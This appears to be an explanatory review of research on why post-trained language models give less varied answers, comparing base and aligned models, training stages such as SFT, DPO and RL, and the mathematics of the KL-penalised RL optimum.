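Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same thing ten times would typically have produced two useful answers. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o answered each request five times. When asked for the best car of 2023, it recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time. When asked for a Fields Medal winner, it named Maryam Mirzakhani four times. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, it suggested a version of Silver Mist three times, and Luna Cascade and Luna Mist once each.

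The smallest models had the most distinct answers, but many of those answers were poor. Zhang and colleagues also computed a score that combines novelty with quality. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, an answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing, and later answers count for less because the user may already have stopped asking:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_{\text{new } i} 0.8^{\,i-1}\,u_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 0.8^{\,i-1}}$$

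Here *uᵢ* is the rating of the *i*-th answer, 0.8 is the assumed chance that the user asks again, and the upper sum includes only answers that don't repeat an earlier one. A model that gave one perfect answer ten times would score 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 2.36. Llama 3.2 1B scored only 2.81 despite its 6.74 distinct answers, while Gemma 2 2B, also very small, had the highest score, 4.63. So only some of the small models' extra variety was useful.

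The classifier makes errors, so every count in the table is approximate. Those errors can't easily explain the gap between 1.76 and 6.74, unless the classifier tended to count clumsy or confused answers as new ideas, which would inflate the smallest models' counts. All 20 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures describe chatbots that their developers have since replaced.

### Comparisons with base models

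Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 8B gave about three times as many distinct answers as the post-trained version. In that case at least, most of the repetition came from post-training rather than the base model.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made a broader comparison, using the base version of Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and four post-trained versions of each. Three came from successive stages of Tülu, an open post-training recipe that begins with SFT, adds DPO and finishes with RL. The fourth was Meta's own chatbot, Llama-Instruct, trained with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several responses and training on the best).

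The simplest test was to ask each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were fairly close to evenly spread, although 7 was already the most common. The post-trained models were at least about ten times further from an even spread, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. People are also known to favor 7 when asked for a random number, so post-training seems to have amplified a bias that the base models learned from human text.

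When the researchers asked for ten numbers in one response, all the models spread their answers more evenly. At the larger size, the three Tülu versions came closer to an even spread than the base model did, but the post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats. A random list of ten numbers from this range usually contains several repeats, and the base models' lists had about the right number. Post-trained models can therefore use the full range of answers when they can see their earlier ones, which they can't do across separate conversations.

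West and Potts also had the models play games in which predictable players do worse. In a version of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place each round while an opponent, who knew the model's probabilities, searched the likeliest spot. A player choosing at random would finish with a net score (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of 71.4. The larger base model scored 51.0 and Llama-Instruct scored −38.0. In rock-paper-scissors against the same kind of opponent, the larger base model scored −15.0 and Llama-Instruct scored −50.1. Llama-Instruct's next move was almost certain in some rounds, whereas the base model usually gave its most likely move a probability of about a half.

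The games measure how evenly a model chooses among a few options listed in the prompt. A model could do this badly and still have many ideas for a story. West and Potts tested creative work with poetry contests. The larger base model, Llama-Instruct and the final Tülu model each wrote 20 four-line poems, five each on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Crowd workers made 720 comparisons between random pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference.

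The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests. If the three models had been equally good, that would have happened about once in 81 tries. The base model never wrote the most pleasant poem, and its poems had the lowest median rank for overall preference, although one was the workers' favourite in its contest. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08).

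The contests were small and picked only the best poem for each quality. This favors a model with uneven output, because one excellent poem wins even if the other four are bad. The poems were also judged one at a time, so five very original poems about coffee could have shared the same central idea. The number test is better evidence of narrowing within a single prompt, while the poetry contests are more useful for showing that people notice and sometimes value what the base model does differently.

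### One person asked many times, or many people asked once

Studies that compare chatbots with people nearly always use a group rather than an individual. For *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written, and together they gave more distinct answers than GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 2.0 Pro gave in eight separate conversations. Asked for the best car of 2023, each named a different one. Asked to name a filly, they chose Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. All eight worked or studied at one institution, so the researchers regard their variety as a rough lower bound on what people in general would produce.

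But if one of those eight people answered the car question eight times, with no memory of the earlier answers, they would probably say Honda Civic every time. Zhang and colleagues raise this point and leave open whether a chatbot should behave like a varied crowd or like one consistent person.

A short formula separates the two kinds of variety. Let *p*ⱼₖ be the chance that person *j* gives answer *k*, let *p̄*ₖ be the average of that chance over all *m* people, and measure diversity as the chance that two random answers differ. Then:

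$$1-\sum_k \bar p_k^{\,2} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_j\Big(1-\sum_k p_{jk}^{2}\Big)\;+\;\sum_k \mathrm{Var}_j(p_{jk})$$

The left side is the diversity of the whole group. The first term on the right is the average diversity within one person's answers, and the second is the diversity that comes from differences between people. If the eight people each name a different car and never change their answer, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.875, so the group's diversity is 0.875. A single chatbot has only the first term. GPT-4o named the RAV4 all five times, so it scores 0, which is far below the group but the same as each person in it.

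Whether to compare a chatbot with a group of people or with one person depends on how it is used. If a thousand students ask one chatbot for an essay topic, its answers replace a thousand people's ideas, so their diversity should be compared with that of the group. To find out whether a chatbot is a less inventive partner than a colleague, the fair comparison is with one colleague asked repeatedly. Even then, the colleague remembers their earlier suggestions and will usually try something else, whereas a chatbot starts a new conversation without that memory.

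Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, avoid the mismatch by comparing a group of 22 models with a group of 102 people on three standard creativity tests. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork or a pair of trousers. Forward Flow asks for a chain of up to twenty associations from a starting word. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. These tests produce short lists, so a shared prose style couldn't make the models look more alike than they were. For the statistical tests, the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers.

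The models did as well as the people or better when judged individually, but their answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. A system prompt that encouraged creativity made the models' answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's. The researchers removed 12 of the original 114 participants as suspected bots. Because others might have secretly used a chatbot, they also checked the result against human answers from before such tools were common. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human responses to three prompts but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

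*IDEAFix* (2026) found a similar split between individual and collective creativity. Certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made single ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a whole remained similar to one another and focused heavily on digital technology. Like Wenger and Kenett's result, this one concerns different people using different models. Neither result measures how many different uses for a fork GPT-4o would list over a hundred separate conversations.

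In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) measured both kinds of variety. They used an existing experiment in which people twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". One person's two choices were usually closer than the choices of two different people, so the group contained people with different associations. The score for this gap was 15.82.

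To imitate a group, the researchers ran each model as 150 simulated people. They either raised the temperature or put text before the question, which was a description of a person (race, gender, home town, age and job), an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, or that sentence with its words scrambled. No model came near 15.82 in any condition. Adding text increased variety more than raising the temperature did, but irrelevant or scrambled text increased it more than descriptions of people, so much of the extra variety was probably noise.

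A second task asked which of two things was more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers then estimated the probability that the group held more than one concept of each thing. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. For most models, it was much lower and didn't show the increase for politicians. The people that the models simulated disagreed at least as often as real people, but rarely split into consistent camps. Repeated sampling can therefore produce many different answers without producing different points of view.

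Models with preference tuning generally scored lower than their counterparts without it. The estimated difference was about 0.5 points on the colour task, where people scored 15.82, and 0.08 on the probability of several concepts. The title is accurate in saying that alignment reduces diversity, but these effects are small compared with the gap between the models and people. Most of that gap was already present in the fine-tuned models without preference tuning. The study couldn't compare either kind with a base model, because the only one it tested gave too many invalid answers.

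### Are newer models more varied?

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, reports that the variety of factual claims in language models' answers has generally increased over time. According to the university's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the researchers tested 27 models on 155 topics, from the Falklands War to K-pop, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic, and collected around 70 million claims. GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, but they were at least 18.7% less varied than the results of a Google search.

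Zhang and colleagues report the opposite tendency, with larger and more capable models in the same family usually giving fewer distinct answers. They call this trend concerning. In the Gemma 2 family, the count falls from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03 as the models get bigger. Google released those three models as one generation, so this compares sizes rather than generations. Between generations, the count sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave more distinct answers than Gemini 1.5 Pro (2.25 against 1.85), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer than Claude 3 Opus (1.76 against 2.04).

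When asked for metaphors, newer models seem to repeat themselves about as much as older ones. Schaeffer and colleagues tested newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's responses to the same prompt, in line with what *Artificial Hivemind* had reported for older models. The two studies used different prompts and a different mix of models, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but a large one would probably have shown up.

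The Copenhagen result is compatible with the others because it comes from a different task and measures variety in individual claims about the world. Two accounts of the Falklands War can share an outline and a conclusion but contain dozens of different claims, and *NoveltyBench* might well count them as one answer. A model that has learned more facts can make a wider range of claims without producing any new metaphors for time.

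The prompts differ too. The Copenhagen researchers worded their questions in 200 ways, while the other two studies repeated one prompt exactly. A newer model might follow the details of each question more closely, so its claims could vary more across different prompts even if it gives the same answer to a repeated one. This would help people who ask specific questions, but not someone who repeats a general request, such as one for a metaphor.

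The 18.7% gap is also between one model and many people, since a page of search results includes the work of many writers. That comparison is sensible for anyone worried about chatbots replacing search, but it doesn't show whether training made any particular model narrower.

### The missing comparison

Most of these studies tested only finished chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* lists training data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with other models' output as possible causes of repetition, but leaves identifying the actual causes to later work. *NoveltyBench* compares small and large models, but can't separate the effect of size from the effects of differences in their training.

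Murthy and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of RL by comparing models before and after preference tuning, but only one of their pairs, OpenChat and Starling, differed by a stage of RL. OpenChat had itself already been through an earlier form of RL fine-tuning. The other pairs differed by DPO. The Llama chatbot trained with RLHF couldn't be compared with its base model because the researchers had excluded the base model.

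West and Potts's results for Tülu come closest to a before-and-after test of RL, since the last two versions differ by the final RL stage. In hide-and-seek, the larger model's net score fell from 51.0 for the base version to 6.2 after SFT, −30.2 after DPO and −33.6 after RL.

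## Is reinforcement learning the cause, or another stage of training?

The larger Tülu model lost 84.6 points at hide-and-seek, and only 3.4 of those came from the RL stage. RL is still widely blamed for mode collapse, partly because of a mistake about one OpenAI model.

### A mistaken diagnosis

In 2022, a researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, published an online post comparing text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI offered before ChatGPT, with davinci, an older model trained only to predict text. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 tended to reply that the question had no single answer. The researcher edited some of these replies partway through and had the model continue from there, and it often ended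 with the same sentence as before, word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies turned into nonsense without first becoming a range of sensible alternatives.

The researcher blamed RLHF, but OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. According to its documentation, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The researcher added a correction and an apology, noting that dozens of people had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" over several months without anybody pointing out the error. The observations still stood, but as evidence about a form of supervised fine-tuning.

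Some of the examples were also weaker than they looked. A reader who repeated the question about bugs found that the model had about a 36% probability of replying that there was no simple answer, and that about half the time it simply said bugs are real. The comparison with davinci was doubtful too, because text-davinci-002 had probably started from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

In 2023, a second post from Conjecture disputed the general claim that RLHF causes more mode collapse than other fine-tuning. It compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. On the original random-number prompt, the RLHF model didn't settle on 97. Across several such prompts, no model was consistently the least varied. The base model was the least varied on one of them, though text-davinci-002 may not have been giving proper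 numbers there. In another of the original examples, a story about a lawyer hired to represent a chatbot kept ending with the lawyer walking out. The older davinci model wrote that ending too, in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature of 0.3.

The second post also gave a theoretical reason for doubt. RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from its starting distribution. If the model's distribution stays close enough to the starting one, its entropy must stay close as well. Ordinary SFT has no such penalty. The argument is reasonable for very small movements, but the post acknowledges that the mathematical bound may be too loose to matter in practice, and developers choose the penalty's strength.

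OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published shortly afterwards, provided evidence on the other side. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, with its probability concentrated on fewer answers. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. According to a note added to the second post, this is a case of RLHF lowering entropy, but the effect is still less clear-cut than people had assumed, and nobody had given a strong argument for expecting more of it from RLHF than from SFT. GPT-4's overconfidence on questions with a right answer is only loosely related to the number of story ideas it produces.

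One commenter objected that the second post measured the wrong thing. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 kept writing sentimental verse whatever the instructions, while text-davinci-002 could easily switch between forms. Token entropy can stay high in a model that repeats itself like this. The objection doesn't affect the random-number results, where one token is the whole answer, but it limits what those results can show about creative requests.

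Neither post compares a model before and after RL. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 by different methods and published few details. RL may even have played a part in text-davinci-002, because OpenAI described its method as distilling the best completions "from all of our models", which may have included RLHF models. The second post calls this an unlikely explanation for text-davinci-002's repetition, since text-davinci-003 repeated itself less. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so the completions must have come from other models.

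### The first controlled comparisons

Researchers had to train models themselves to separate the stages. Kirk et al. (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction-following tasks, using two base models. They followed the standard procedure, in which RLHF starts from the SFT model, so the comparison is close to a before-and-after test of RL.

"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" measured diversity among responses to the same prompt (per-input) and among responses to different prompts (cross-input). It used Expectation-Adjusted Distinct for wording, embedding distance for content and natural language inference for logical disagreement. RLHF produced less diverse responses than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), both per-input and cross-input. RLHF also generalised better to prompts unlike those in training, so developers who chose SFT for its variety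 would have given up some of that generalisation.

An anecdote from OpenAI is an extreme example of the cross-input effect. Researchers trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. In one case the model stopped its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Such a model might still write many different wedding stories from a single opening.

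Kirk and Mediratta's result is good evidence that RLHF can reduce a model's variety further after SFT. It doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed, because the comparison begins after that stage. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* follows a series of models through each step of a controlled pipeline and also compares them with some openly released models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, it attributes the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward step.

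Studies of other tasks attribute the loss of diversity to other stages. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* traces the loss on reasoning problems to SFT. During SFT, a model's first attempts improve, but its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts falls, and subsequent RL doesn't restore it. Karouzos and colleagues cite a study of story writing that found the steepest drop at DPO. These studies used different models, data and tasks, any of which could explain the disagreement.

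### One model family, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model. The checkpoints come from three training lines. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before answering, and models in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then RL with verifiable rewards. The third line, RL-Zero, applies RL to the base model with no other post-training. It includes six models that received different rewards or amounts of training.

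The researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task. The tasks included summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between responses to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

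| Line of training | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

SFT has the largest effect in both the Instruct and Think lines. RL has the smallest effect in the Instruct line and slightly reverses the narrowing in the Think line. The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model.

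The −38 in the Instruct row is the net effect of two rounds of SFT, because the developers began Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT. The first round reduced diversity from 100% of the base model's to 38%, and the second, on different data, brought it back up to 62%. DPO then lowered it to 39% and RL to 34%. SFT therefore caused both the largest fall and the largest rise in the whole experiment. Its effect evidently depends on the training examples, although Karouzos and colleagues caution that part of the rise may come simply from retraining a model that has already collapsed.

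Averages over 15 tasks also hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows the four tasks most like asking a chatbot for ideas or opinions, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
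| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

On the four open-ended tasks, RL never removed more than 4% of the base diversity, but on GSM8K it removed 37% in the Instruct line. Without GSM8K, Instruct's average loss from RL would be about 2% instead of 5%. More than half of the GSM8K loss reversed an increase from the preceding DPO stage. GSM8K's school maths problems usually have one answer and one obvious way to reach it, so it makes sense that rewarding correct answers would have its clearest effect there.

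DPO removed more diversity from the model that had more left. It removed 23% of the base diversity from the Instruct model, which still had 62%, but only 4% from the Think model, which had 38%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has converged, the preferred and rejected responses in the training data both resemble its usual answer, so DPO has little difference to learn from. They didn't test this directly, but the possibility makes any table of this kind harder to interpret. RL comes last in both lines, so it may remove little because its effect is weak or because the earlier stages left little to remove.

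### RL applied straight to the base model

The RL-Zero models avoid that problem because they start with all of the base model's variety. They kept 93% of it on average, which looks like strong evidence that RL doesn't reduce variety much.

But the training had barely changed the accuracy of some of these models. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt and the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61%, while the final Instruct model solved 80% and the final Think model 93%. On the algebra problems, the base model scored 50% and the RL-Zero models scored between 48% and 54%. These results are therefore weak evidence about how varied a model's solutions would be after RL that substantially improved its maths. The comparison also doesn't test RL against SFT and DPO at equal strength, because the Instruct and Think lines produced much more capable models.

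Where RL did change the models, the results were mixed. On Alpaca, three of the six RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's embedding distance, and the other three kept only about half. The model that lost the most distance was trained with a general mix of rewards. Its Alpaca answers also improved the most, and a judge model preferred them to the base model's in 77% of comparisons. But this model's Vendi Score, which uses the same embeddings, fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so it's hard to say how many ideas were lost.

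The clearest case of RL teaching a base model something comes from programming. The developers trained one RL-Zero model for more steps with a reward for working code, and its success rate on the HumanEval problems rose from about 2% to 67%. Its programs as a whole were slightly more diverse than the base model's. Among correct programs, the embedding distance fell from 0.123 to 0.071, while a measure that compares the structure of the code fell only from 0.590 to 0.576. The base model wrote so few correct programs that these comparisons rest on a small and possibly unusual set of problems.

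Karouzos and colleagues argue that the type of reward affects how much diversity a model keeps. The model rewarded for following formatting instructions kept 99% of the base diversity on average, the one rewarded for code kept 88%, and those rewarded for maths fell in between. Much of this gap comes from one task, CRUXEval, in which the model predicts the output of a short program. The formatting model's embedding distance on that task rose from 0.239 to 0.491. Without CRUXEval, the formatting model kept about 93% and the code model about 89%, so the evidence for this ordering is weak, though the ordering may be real.

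All of the RL in this experiment is also the newer kind, which doesn't use the human-preference reward model that defines RLHF. DPO is the stage that trains the Olmo models on preference data. The results are therefore compatible with Kirk and Mediratta's finding that RLHF narrows a model after SFT, and DPO's effect on the Instruct line gives that finding some indirect support.

### Did the stories have fewer ideas?

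WritingPrompts, which asks for a short story, is the most informative task for counting ideas. On this task, the expectation-adjusted score for wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues found similar changes on other open-ended tasks.

Part of the rise in wording diversity may come from less repetition within each story, rather than from more ways of telling the same story. Base models often get stuck repeating a phrase, especially at low temperatures, and a story that repeats itself has few different n-grams for its length. Post-training usually stops this repetition.

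By the NLI measure, the final Think model's stories were nearly as distinct as the base model's, although their embedding distance had fallen by 63%. A score of 0 means that the responses entail each other, 1 means that they're neutral on average, and anything above 1 means that contradictions outnumber entailments. On stories, the base model scored 1.16, the final Think model 1.12 and the final Instruct model 1.02.

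The two results can't both be right about the number of ideas, and possibly neither is. Suppose a model writes two stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter from a dead brother. In one, a keeper called Elias finds it during a storm, and in the other, a keeper called Mara finds it on a calm morning. An NLI model may well label parts of these stories contradictory, though most readers would call them the same story with the details changed. The researchers also compared sentences by position, matching the third sentence of one story with the third of another. If two stories told the same plot at different speeds, most of these pairs would be unrelated and score close to 1. One would therefore expect roughly that score from any two stories, original or not.

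Embedding distance could be wrong in the other direction, since post-training gives stories a common length, tone and polish that may count as similarity even when the plots differ. The base model's high score may also come partly from stories that stray from the prompt or become incoherent. A judge model preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, which suggests that the base model wrote many poor ones.

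The Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 on stories, which Karouzos and colleagues describe as a fall in the effective number of modes. The score is computed from the same embeddings as the distance, so it can't settle the disagreement. That would require sorting the stories by plot at every checkpoint, with a rule that readers could inspect. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that SFT changed the stories more than RL did, but it doesn't show how much of that change was a loss of ideas.

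The disagreement between the measures matters more on the questions about contested values. Embedding distance fell by 78% in the Think model, but its NLI score stayed at 1.04, so its responses still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed. The Instruct model's score fell to 0.95. Karouzos and colleagues say that they can't tell whether the Think model is still offering several points of view or is just inconsistent, and that their measures don't identify the perspectives a model has lost.

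### Switching off the reasoning

Think and Instruct models differ in format as well as training data, because only the Think models reason before they answer. Reasoning first could itself make their conclusions more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block where the Think models' reasoning would normally go, which made them answer immediately. If the format caused the narrowing, skipping the reasoning should restore diversity.

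Suppressing the model's reasoning didn't recover diversity on most tasks. For stories, embedding distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, far below the base model's 0.540. The distance barely changed for GSM8K and contested values, and it fell by about half on HumanEval. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on both HumanEval and the geometry problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning didn't recover diversity on any task.

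Their own figures contradict the second half of that conclusion for summaries.

| Summarisation task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News articles (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News articles (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Switching off the reasoning closed more than four fifths of the gap in diversity with the base model for Reddit posts, and about two thirds for CNN/DailyMail. The summaries also got worse. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model preferred the Think model's summary to a reference summary in 98% of comparisons with reasoning on, but only 50% with it off. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from summaries that are bad in different ways. The general claim still needs an exception, but the test can't cleanly isolate the effect of the format because it runs the models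 in a condition they weren't trained for.

The researchers also removed the reasoning from every response before measuring diversity. Two responses that reached the same answer through different reasoning would count as the same if their final write-ups were alike. This doesn't matter to someone who wants varied answers, but it means the results don't show whether the Think models consider fewer possibilities while reasoning.

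### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

A model that stops making mistakes will usually produce less varied responses, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. On six tasks where a program can check the response, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all 16 responses and again among only the correct ones. They treated a drop in distance among the correct responses as a real loss of variety, and attributed the rest of the overall drop to the removal of errors.

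Genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which asks for text that meets exact formatting rules, and 57 to 64% on the maths tasks. It made up 38% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval. These shares are rough. Comparing the reported average falls instead would give about 70% for the Think model on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP. Each model's figure for correct responses also comes only from prompts that it answered correctly at least twice, so a weak model and a strong one are compared on different problems.

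The loss of diversity among correct answers is also small. On GSM8K, the Vendi Score of correct answers fell from 1.7 for the base model to 1.3 for the final Think model, so even the base model mostly solved each problem in one way. On HumanEval, some of the uniformity might come from memorization, because between 15% and 30% of the text in the test problems also appears in the SFT and DPO data. However, the same overall patterns appeared on tasks with almost no overlap.

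When a model's correct answers become less varied, it benefits less from majority voting, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Much of that difference arose because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. The algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because the RL-Zero model trained on maths and the Think model without its reasoning both scored about 49% on them. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the other model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting mostly lowered accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

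### What SFT imitates

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the large fall in diversity at SFT to the source of the examples. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million responses written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct model's second round of SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several versions of GPT. A model that imitates two similar teacher models will learn the narrow range of responses they have in common, so the researchers advise developers who value diversity to use more teachers with different training.

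Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) separately support this advice in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They fine-tuned models on synthetic data from different numbers of sources and found that more diverse sources helped preserve the breadth of the models' output. In the Olmo experiment, however, several other things changed along with the number of teachers. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software tools, and the model started from a different checkpoint. Karouzos and colleagues describe the link with data composition as a correlation and leave direct tests to later work.

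RL is harder to rule out as a cause when the teacher models were themselves trained with it, as DeepSeek-R1 was. If RL had narrowed DeepSeek-R1's responses, a model trained to imitate them would inherit the narrowing during SFT, and in a comparison of checkpoints the loss would appear to come from SFT. The same thing could have happened with text-davinci-002 if its highly rated examples came from RLHF models. Testing this would require fine-tuning the same base model twice, once on a teacher's responses from before RL and once on its responses from after, with the same prompts and number of examples.

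## Why would reinforcement learning favour one good answer over another?

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers. Before RL, a model gives the first with probability 0.3, the second with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. A checker gives either correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. RL tries to maximise the expected reward, which is the average over all responses, weighted by how likely the model is to give them:

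$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)$$

A model would score 1 whether it always gave the first answer, always gave the second, or chose between them at random. This objective therefore favours neither variety nor repetition. If RL makes a model settle on one answer, the cause must be the rewards, what developers add to the objective, or the way training moves the model towards the maximum score.

### The best model under a KL penalty

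In RLHF, developers usually subtract a KL penalty. Here π_ref is the model's starting distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Both sums can go under one logarithm:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because its values don't sum to one. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, gives one:

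$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The term β log *Z* doesn't depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π*. Its probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by exp(*R*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO has the same objective, so in principle it has the same optimum.

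*Z* cancels when one compares two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and they keep their starting ratio. In the example, the probabilities of the correct answers rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25, and the wrong answers almost disappear. Ten samples contain an average of 1.6 different correct answers before training and 1.9 afterwards. With perfectly optimised RL and pass-or-fail rewards, a user would therefore see more correct ideas and fewer wrong ones.

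Unequal rewards have a different effect. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and a reward model gives one 1.0 and the other 0.9.

| β | Factor by which the better answer gains | Its share of the two at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

At β = 0.02, the slightly worse answer would have to be 148 times as likely as the better one before training to end up equally likely. Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

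The formula applies to single responses, but an idea is a group of them. An idea's probability grows in proportion to the average of exp(*R*/β) over its wordings, and a few wordings with very high rewards can largely determine that average. Suppose two ideas start out equally likely. Every wording of the first earns 0.9, while 1% of the second's wordings earn 1.0 and the rest earn 0.8. The second idea has the lower average reward, but at β = 0.02 it gets about 60% of the probability.

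### Does the objective itself cause the collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this optimum to argue that RL should reduce diversity when it succeeds. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation, they say, the best model under common settings gives nearly all its probability to one kind of answer. They name two such settings: a weak KL penalty with varied rewards, as in the bottom rows of the table, and equal rewards for answers whose starting probabilities differ greatly.

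The argument is convincing for varied rewards. For equal rewards, "collapse" is a misleading word, because the RL optimum only preserves an imbalance the starting model already had. If SFT had made one correct idea fifteen times as common as another, the RL optimum would keep that ratio.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. That is strictly true, but a response whose probability has shrunk by a factor of 10⁴³ will almost never be sampled.

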